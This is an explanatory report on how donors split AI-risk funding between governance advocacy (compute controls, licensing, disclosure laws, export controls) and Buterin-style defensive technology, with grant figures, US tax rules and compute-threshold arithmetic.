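# Funding AI regulation and governance advocacy versus building defensive technology

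## Who pays for AI governance work, and who pays for defensive technology?

A handful of donors pay for most of the charitable work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). They worry mainly that people could use a capable AI system to do harm on a huge scale, for instance by designing a pathogen, or that developers could lose control of a system that acts on its own. The donors largely agree about these dangers but disagree about what to fund. Some fund AI governance, which includes research, staff, advocacy and campaigns meant to change the laws, standards or agreements that bind AI developers. Others fund defensive technology, meaning tools that make accidents or successful attacks less likely or less harmful, such as verified software, secure hardware or early detection of new pathogens.

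In April 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, computing power and international agreements, won a two-year grant of $11,510,081, according to Good Ventures' public grant record, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In January 2026 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, announced that he had set aside 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, for open-source software and hardware whose security users can check for themselves. The think tank writes proposals that would require AI companies to behave differently if a government adopted them. If engineers finish the hardware and people buy it, attackers will have fewer ways in, whatever the AI companies do.

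Grantmakers use the term "theory of change" for the steps that lead from a payment to the outcome the donor wants. A theory of change is the first criterion in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026. The think tank's plan depends on officials and legislators, the hardware project's depends on engineers, manufacturers and customers, and either can fail at any step.

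Compute governance regulates AI development by controlling AI chips and data centres or using information about them. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Liability makes developers pay for harm after it occurs, without requiring prior permission. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. Licensing and liability are both harder to apply to these models because the developer cannot recall the copies.

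### The donors behind governance work

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped them give over $4 billion to causes that include malaria, housing and farm animals as well as AI.

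Coefficient Giving began making AI grants in 2015. According to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the grants pay for better public knowledge of what AI systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and people and institutions. Governance is one part of this. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its funding across different approaches. It also pays for biological defences on a large scale, so it is a poor example of a donor that trusts only in regulation.

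Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, directs money mainly by advising rich donors on where to give. It reported directing over $50 million in 2025 across catastrophic risks in general. Its AI team identified US policy advocacy as one of the areas short of money. One of its public funds has also backed talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and efforts to train people for government work. Coefficient gave Longview some of its early operating money, so the two are less independent than their names suggest.

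Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 the fund distributed about $35 million among 89 organisations, most of it for work on AI. He is the most open of the big donors about wanting to restrain the technology. His published priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. They also include safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware, which engineers have to develop before regulators can require them.

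The Future of Life Institute (FLI) fits poorly with these funders, though people usually group it with them. It campaigns as well as making grants, and is best known for a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark were among its founders, but its largest gift came in 2021, in cryptocurrency, from Buterin, who has since broken with its political campaigning. FLI, one of the most prominent advocates of regulation, therefore owes much of its budget to a man now closely identified with defensive technology.

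### How much of the money goes to governance

Critics often describe the money linked to effective altruism as a large fund to campaign for compute controls and licensing. The overall totals are large. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving counted $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Outside estimates of its AI safety giving are similar, at about $400 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026.

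None of these figures is specific to governance. The outside estimates cover AI safety grants of every kind. Coefficient reports its totals under the heading "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and it is unclear whether that includes policy grants at all. According to Berger's letter, funding for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the $351 million includes governance and both documents count the same way, the remaining $194 million covers governance, security work, and training and recruiting people for the field. Governance funding would then be at most $194 million and could be much lower.

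Adding up individual grants works a little better, because Coefficient publishes many of them. Part of Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants, from around the start of 2025, has 24 entries with stated amounts, totaling $27.9 million. Seven of them plainly fund policy research, advocacy or training for policy careers, and they total $12.5 million, or 45 percent. That share is much larger than the annual reports suggest, but the sample is small and arbitrary, and one large technical grant would greatly reduce the percentage.

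The table lists Coefficient's largest recently announced awards alongside the policy grants that are easiest to identify. RAND, a large American research organisation, received a gift to spend at its president's discretion. Open Philanthropy noted that he gave it to a centre for technology and security policy. Open Philanthropy describes the Safe AI Forum's money as two grants for work on AI policy.

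| Recipient | What the money is for | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | Over $70 million, two years |
| Epoch AI | Data and benchmarks on AI progress | $68 million, three years |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | General support for a policy think tank | $11.5 million, two years |
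| RAND | Technology and security policy | $6.0 million |
| University of Oxford | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | General support, February 2025 | $3.0 million |
| Global Shield | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks | $2.3 million |
| Safe AI Forum | AI policy work | $1.2 million |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Initiative on export controls for AI chips | $0.24 million |

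The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the top three awards come from Coefficient's recent expansion, while most of the policy grants date from when the whole budget was much smaller. When Coefficient closed its governance call, it said it expected to keep raising its governance giving through 2026, and it has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Later policy grants may be far bigger than these.

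Few grants name compute, and none in either list mentions licensing. Only one of the 24 grants in the list has chip policy in its title, the $240,597 for export controls, which is less than 1 percent of the total. Another $615,000 went to the University of Illinois for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an auditor verify a claim about an AI system without seeing the confidential data behind it. Open Philanthropy also lists a workshop on compute strategy among its awards to GovAI, a British research centre.

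Grant titles undercount this funding, though, probably by a lot, because recipients can spend general support on whatever they think best. Compute governance is one of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's three subjects, so an unknown part of its $11.5 million pays for that work. GovAI, which has also worked on compute governance, received close to $10 million in general support and fieldbuilding grants between 2023 and February 2025. Coefficient's call for governance proposals gives compute governance as an example of technical work it would fund, and liability as an example of legal work. Its examples don't include licensing, but Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, included a licence requirement for frontier models in a list of tentative policy ideas in 2023.

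Coefficient doesn't publish enough to establish what share of its AI funding goes to governance, and no public accounts support the belief that licensing and compute control absorb a large part of it. Coefficient's staff have said that most of their funding in the field goes to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and less to advocating specific interventions. The size of its first grants is consistent with that. According to Coefficient's call, they are usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, which would pay for a research team but would cover little of a national lobbying campaign.

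### Where d/acc came from

Donors who fund defensive technology take much of their outlook from one blog post, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). Buterin published the essay, which runs to about 10,000 words (Fortune, 2023), on 27 November 2023. It replied to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published in October, which argued for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets as the way to build it.

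Buterin agrees with Andreessen in much of his reply. He thinks the benefits of technology are enormous and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century, in which both world wars appear as dips in a rising line. He disagrees with Andreessen about the direction technology should take. He argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can reduce the harm others do. He thinks the profit motive alone will not select the right ones, so people have to choose them deliberately. He illustrates this with three pictures. The anti-technology picture has safety behind and dystopia ahead, the accelerationist picture has danger behind and utopia ahead, and his own has danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

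Buterin's essay treats AI separately because he accepts that it could threaten human existence in a way that most technologies do not. Even so, he dislikes the obvious response of putting its development under firm government control. According to *AISN #27*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue on the essay, he reasons that political leaders such as Stalin and Mao deliberately carried out many of history's worst catastrophes, and that AI could make it easier for a brutal regime to watch and control a population.

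Buterin had also run informal polls before he wrote, asking whether people would rather see a technology too dangerous for general use monopolised or delayed by ten years. Respondents chose delay by a wide margin on three platforms and with three different candidates for monopolist. Polls of one's own followers prove little about the public, but these show that, at least for this audience, dislike of a single controller can outweigh dislike of slowness. This counts against the assumption that technologists will always prefer speed.

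His alternative is d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential development, the last of which means speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He names four fields:

- physical infrastructure that keeps food, energy and communications going after a disaster;
- protection against disease, through cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and monitoring for new pathogens;
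- computer security, including AI that finds and repairs flaws before attackers use them, and systems with provable security;
- tools that help people to judge what is true, such as prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches corrections to posts when readers who usually disagree both find them helpful.

The name plays on effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described that movement the same week as a strongly free-market faction that included Andreessen and opposed effective altruists in the fight over OpenAI's leadership. People confuse the two labels, but e/acc supporters want technology in general to go faster and expect the market to sort out the results, while d/acc supporters want to speed up particular technologies because they consider others, including advanced AI, dangerous. Buterin is closer to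 the people who fund governance than to Andreessen on the danger of advanced AI. Tallinn commented on the essay before publication, as did Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI.

### The donors behind defensive technology

Buterin is both the central donor and the author of the idea. He funded defences before he had a name for them, through Balvi, his fund for work against Covid and other airborne disease. In 2026 he set aside ether to extend the same approach to computers. Other people who made money in cryptocurrency fund similar work, often in cryptography and secure software. Their giving is hard to add up because part of it consists of tokens or investments in start-ups, which don't appear in a list of grants like Coefficient's, so any comparison of totals between the two sides will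 be lopsided.

Entrepreneur First, a London firm that invests in people before they have founded a company, runs a programme called def/acc for founders who want to build defensive products. The firm makes venture investments and hopes to profit from them, so a company that sells security software to banks may be a good fit, while a free public tool with no paying customers probably needs a donor like Buterin.

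The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, may soon outspend all of them, though it is not a d/acc donor. It made no AI safety grants in 2025, and estimates for 2026 run to about $250 million. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads its "AI resilience" team, whose priorities are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The first two fit Buterin's essay. But d/acc favours defences that work without a central controller, and the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with one of the few companies that could become such a controller. A respirator or a patched server protects people equally well whoever paid for it, so for a donor worried about concentrated power, the source of the money matters much less than which defences are built and who gets to use them first.

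## How is money for AI governance supposed to reduce risk?

A grant for AI governance protects people only once it leads a developer to act differently, whereas a hospital air filter protects patients as soon as someone switches it on. For a grant to have that effect, researchers have to work out what a rule should require, trained staff have to take the idea into government, and advocates have to help turn it into a draft. A legislature or standards body then has to adopt the draft, an agency has to enforce it, and developers have to change what they do.

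If each of these six links held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 12 percent of the time. That estimate is a little too low, because a grant can skip links when a company adopts a researcher's proposal without waiting for a law. The argument for accepting long odds is that the potential benefit is large, since a rule that works binds every developer in its territory, including those that would never buy a safety product.

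### Research and trained staff

Research grants pay people to settle details that busy officials leave open. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for policies specific enough for policymakers to debate and put into practice, and was also willing to fund a study that found a policy unworkable. Some research grants are tiny, such as the $50,532 Open Philanthropy spent on GovAI's workshop on compute strategy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop*, which copies the grant record, the money was for bringing together experts on chip design, large-model infrastructure and governance to discuss how compute governance could reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

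A research grant can fail without anyone noticing. The proposal it funds may be wrong, officials may never read it, or it may reach them after they have decided.

Funders therefore also pay to train people who know the research and can work where the decisions happen. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $441,613 for field-building, the funders' word for recruiting and training, on top of general support. An earlier field-building grant to GovAI was for $2,537,600. The activities funded under Coefficient's call include fellowships, mentoring and courses, including for people who already work in government or industry. But some trainees may take what they learn to AI companies, and a new administration may close the office that hired the others. Even a funder that knows how many people it has trained can't easily tell what the government would have done without them.

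### Advocacy, and what US law allows

The Safe AI Forum has other donors besides Open Philanthropy, which gave it the $1.2 million for policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI risks. They fail as advocacy if no government acts on a statement the scientists agree on.

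Other advocates work directly on bills. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means bringing the idea to a legislator, helping draft the text and recruiting supporters. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A bill can pass without achieving what its sponsor wanted if opponents have amended the text until it requires little.

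US tax law limits which of these activities a donor's money can fund. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. These charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying (attempting to influence legislation) and no election campaigning (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Private foundations, which many rich families use for their giving, fall under different rules from other charities, according to the IRS's *Political and lobbying activities*.

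A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit. It may also take part in election campaigns, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). The exact limit on campaigning is unclear. Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* reports that the tax agency once set it at 50 percent of a group's activities, while others recommend 30 or 40 percent. A federal court has since found the agency's standard unconstitutionally vague in a case that one group brought. These organisations don't have to name all their donors publicly, which appeals to some donors and worries critics.

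A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. It may not give money to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the public still might not learn the original source of the money, because a donor can be an organisation with its own donors.

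A grant to a charitable think tank can't pay for a campaign against a hostile legislator. The donor would need to fund a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC separately. Steptoe advises related groups to keep their lobbying and political work apart and document it. A movement with a large research budget can therefore have little money that it may legally spend on elections.

### From a law to changed conduct

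Donors can fund experts who are ready to advise lawmakers when they are willing to change a text. Part of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's $11.5 million may pay for this. The European Union's AI Act shows how such advice can matter. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told the European Commission in August 2021 that its draft did not address general-purpose AI models, which can underpin thousands of different products. The final act includes duties for their developers. This is weak evidence of what FLI's money achieved by itself, because Uuk works for FLI, other groups gave the same warning, and he thinks the gap became politically impossible to ignore only because of ChatGPT.

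A law can also lose its force after it passes. A draft federal bill would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The ban could undo much of what advocates have won in the states.

Governments are responsible for enforcement, and donors can help only in limited ways. They can fund ways to detect breaches, which agencies need before they can punish them. Open Philanthropy's $240,597 for work on chip export controls and its $615,000 for zero-knowledge proofs are examples. Agencies also need staff and the will to act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market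 access*). Later that month the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. By October it was still reviewing the answers, and the requests didn't imply that anyone had broken the law, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Also in October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026) reported criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the act too slowly and with too few resources.

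The last step is changing how developers behave, and funders sometimes target this directly. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $358,850 for work on "tripwire" evaluations, which test whether an AI system has reached a capability that should trigger new precautions. Coefficient's call also covers incident reporting, outside audits and "if-then commitments", in which a company promises a particular safeguard if its models reach a particular capability. Companies can adopt all of these voluntarily, but they can also drop them when they become expensive. A legal duty is harder to drop, but a developer can still meet it on paper by publishing a safety plan and then training the same model in the same way. Rules on developers also don't restrain criminals who run a stolen copy of a model.

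### Why regulators look to chips

A regulator first has to know who is making dangerous models. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power, or "compute", is much easier to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. An inspector can also count a company's chips and check how fast they run.

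The fourth reason is that very few firms can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which most developers use to train AI. These shares are several years old, but new competitors take a long time to appear. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

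Trained models are much harder to control. Anyone who steals or downloads a model can run a copy on fairly little hardware, and regulators would struggle to find it. Sastry and colleagues therefore think rules on how people use AI can't deal with the worst risks unless governments also regulate its development. They compare this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments control ingredients as well as finished weapons.

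Governments could use compute to learn who is able to train powerful models, to direct capacity towards defensive or public uses, or to cut off a developer that breaks the rules. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also discusses more drastic ideas, including physical limits on how many chips can work together and controls that would block a risky training run unless several parties agreed to it. Buterin's soft pause, a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power, would also act through hardware. The paper's authors, who included staff of OpenAI and GovAI, disagreed about which of its ideas were desirable. The paper lists leaks of commercial secrets, loss of privacy and concentration of power among the dangers, and proposes exempting small-scale computing to limit the harm. That exemption leaves a gap, because a specialised model, such as one for military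 use, might need little compute and still be dangerous.

### Reporting duties, export controls and location checks

Reporting requirements are the mildest way to govern AI through compute. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies with very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power to the government. From such reports, officials would learn who could train an advanced model, but not what the model can do.

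Such reports give a cluster's speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Laws on AI models usually count the total number of operations used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives 10²⁰ operations per second as an example of a reporting threshold for clusters and 10²⁵ operations as one for training runs. A cluster running constantly at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the training threshold in about 28 hours, though real clusters don't sustain their full speed. A regulator who knows a cluster's speed can therefore estimate how soon its owner could cross the training threshold.

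Export controls limit which countries can buy the chips. A typical bill, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would set two levels of chip performance. Sellers would need a licence to export chips above the lower level, and the government would prohibit sales of chips above the higher level to countries of concern (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The effect of any licensing system depends on who grants the licences. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed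 with an interim rule in November.

Export controls improve safety mainly if they keep advanced chips in countries that supervise AI, or if governments use access to chips as a bargaining tool. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a bargain, in which only countries that join a common oversight scheme would get the latest chips. Export controls don't directly make American developers more careful.

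Smugglers weaken both uses. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, often through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia. He also describes a way to catch smugglers, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times its reply, which includes a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than this limit allows. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network can cause the same delay.

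The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in early December 2026, would require some way of checking where chips are. It would accept location signals, site inspections or sworn statements from companies, but signals are the hardest to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The association's objection is also less convincing now that Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, as Lau and colleagues report. A more basic limit of the act is that officials who found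 a smuggled chip would have no power to switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

### The ladder from disclosure to licensing

Rules on AI developers range roughly in strictness from requiring them to publish information to requiring them to ask for permission. The table shows the state of these rules in the EU and the United States as of late 2026.

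| Rung | What the developer must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety policies and report serious incidents | In force in California; enacted in New York and Illinois, from January 2027. The EU requires incident reports and technical documentation |
| Registration | Tell the regulator that a model has crossed a threshold | In force in the EU |
| Evaluation | Test the model for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks | In force in the EU |
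| Independent audit | Hire outsiders to check compliance every year | Enacted in Illinois, from January 2028 |
| Approval before release | Take part in government testing before selling the model | Proposed in the US Senate |
| Licensing | Get permission before training or releasing certain models | No such law in the EU or the United States |

California's SB 53 is an example of the least demanding kind of AI regulation. Developers of the largest models must publish how they manage risk and report safety incidents, and the law protects employees who warn regulators of a catastrophic danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These duties are easy to meet, and they give journalists, courts and employees a public promise they can judge a company against. They do little to restrain a company that publishes a weak policy and follows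 it.

The EU asks for more. It applies its strictest rules to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties also apply to developers who release their models openly. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

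In July 2026, Illinois became the only one of the three states to require large developers to pay for an independent audit each year, and its law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act takes effect in January 2027 but the audits don't begin until a year later. So nobody yet knows whether auditors will find problems that the companies would rather hide.

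Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something closer to licensing. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and the model itself if the department asked, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, developers could release models without approval, but the commerce secretary could suspend their work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The European Commission can already restrict a model after release, but developers don't need its approval beforehand.

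"Licence" has other meanings in this debate, which causes confusion. A chip exporter needs a licence to sell hardware to certain buyers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the independent bodies that assess AI companies. Neither requires a developer to get permission to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring that permission, with only supervised developers authorised to train potentially risky systems. In response to fears of bureaucracy, the paper argues that only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year. That may limit the paperwork, but a licensing office could still delay a harmless model or favour established companies.

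Unlike the other measures, liability applies after harm has happened. Two bills in Congress would let people sue the developers or operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The threat of damages can change conduct without a regulator having to guess which models are dangerous. Liability works badly for the catastrophes these donors worry about most, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

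### Counting the compute in a training run

Most of these rules need a test for which models they cover, and the usual one is a compute threshold. Developers can estimate the compute used in training with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

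Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶, so the developer would face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's duties for frontier models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B is a real model of similar size. Austria's regulator puts its training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

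Suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. After one year, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still just above the EU line. The compute needed would fall below the line after about 14 months, and after two years it would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An equally capable model, with the same potential for harm, would then no longer meet the EU's compute test.

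Threefold a year is the low end of the estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026), which go up to 60-fold. At the highest rate, the crossing would take less than four months. Estimates this far apart make it hard to set a line for even a few years ahead, and legislators often need longer than that to pass a law.

### Why thresholds lose their grip, and what can replace them

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers a question, for instance by working through a problem at length or trying several solutions and picking the best. A training threshold doesn't count this computation, which is called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can adjust an existing model,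 typically using less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original. Critics conclude that a fixed training threshold will miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to watch whichever models are most advanced at the time, the threshold can work for years, because leading developers have kept using more compute as well as better methods. If they want to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, efficiency gains are a serious problem, because the ability stays dangerous as more people become able to afford it.

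Supporters reply that governments can change the threshold. The European Commission can do so without sending the whole act back through Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, which is much slower. But repeated cuts would extend the strictest duties beyond a few large companies to smaller developers. If the EU cut its threshold threefold every year, then in a little over four years it would reach 10²³, roughly the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

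Another option is to count inference compute as well as training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two, which would describe a model's abilities better than training compute alone. But customers decide how much inference compute to buy after a model is released, so its developer may not know the figure when the rules have to apply.

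Tests of what a model can do address the danger directly. The FRONTIER Act would base a company's duties on its systems' capabilities, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The EU already considers capabilities and potential impact as well as compute when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. But a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it, and by then a thief may be able to steal it. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a compute threshold is useful for deciding whom to supervise early, even if their duties later depend on a capability test.

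Neither approach would help much if training a dangerous model took little enough compute. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough and no government could monitor all the hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute might also slow gains in training efficiency, because researchers need compute to test new methods. As a counterexample, Sastry and colleagues note that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much compute as others already had.

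## How is money for defensive technology supposed to reduce risk?

Rules on chips and developers work best while few organisations can build dangerous AI. Donors who fund defences expect that period to end, and they want people to be harder to harm by then. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin guesses that a laptop will be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He therefore treats his own proposals for restraint, including the soft pause, as ways to gain time to build defences.

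The "differential" in d/acc comes from an older idea, differential technology development, which includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term in 2002. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later recommended the approach to philanthropic funders of research as well as to governments in *Differential technology development* (2022).

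### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom also proposed a "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the order in which technologies arrive isn't fixed. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines didn't have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Today, researchers are building replacements for nearly all the encryption now in use, because powerful quantum computers could break it and no one has such a machine yet.

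Sandberg's history of bans helps explain why some donors prefer to speed up defensive technology. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly. Training the most advanced AI still needs conspicuous data centres, but demand for it is enormous and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. None of the bans he examined worked perfectly. Nielsen thinks this is a poor reason to dismiss them, since a front-door lock is worth having even if a determined burglar can break it.

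A protective project also needs less agreement than a ban. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of building something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A good defensive project with ten possible funders, each with an independent 10 percent chance of saying yes, would have the same chance of finding at least one.

The "acceleration" in d/acc has a further argument behind it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which large organisations can use the latest science for protection, while small groups that might attack lag T years behind. If science grows at a rate g each year, then

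protective capability ÷ offensive capability = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)ᵀ

where s and o measure how readily science yields protective and offensive tools. With s equal to o and a lag of ten years, the ratio is 1.34 when science grows by 3 percent a year and 1.63 when it grows by 5 percent. Faster science gives attackers better tools too, but their lag then costs them more.

AI could shrink that advantage by helping small groups catch up. If it gave them half the capabilities they lack, the two ratios would fall to 1.15 and 1.24. The model also assumes that large organisations will stay ahead and use their lead to protect people, which is awkward for a movement that distrusts them.

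### Four kinds of defence

Physical defence, one of Buterin's four fields, includes solar panels with batteries. A hospital that has them can disconnect from a failed grid and power itself, so an attack on a power station no longer shuts down every building the station supplied. Buterin thinks physical resilience gets too little attention, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.

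Air filters are a biological defence. A fan pulls the air in a room through fine fibres, which trap the particles that carry a virus. If the air mixes well, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of virus people breathe in. If each infected person would infect three others on average, and clean air cuts that to 1.5, the epidemic still grows, though more slowly. If masks and tests then prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, the average falls to 0.9 and the epidemic dies out. In his follow-up essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way, with widespread filtering and about 60 percent of people following basic precautions.

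In cyber defence, a web browser runs each site's code in a "sandbox", a compartment with no general access to the user's files. A criminal who lures someone to a malicious site must also find a flaw in the sandbox.

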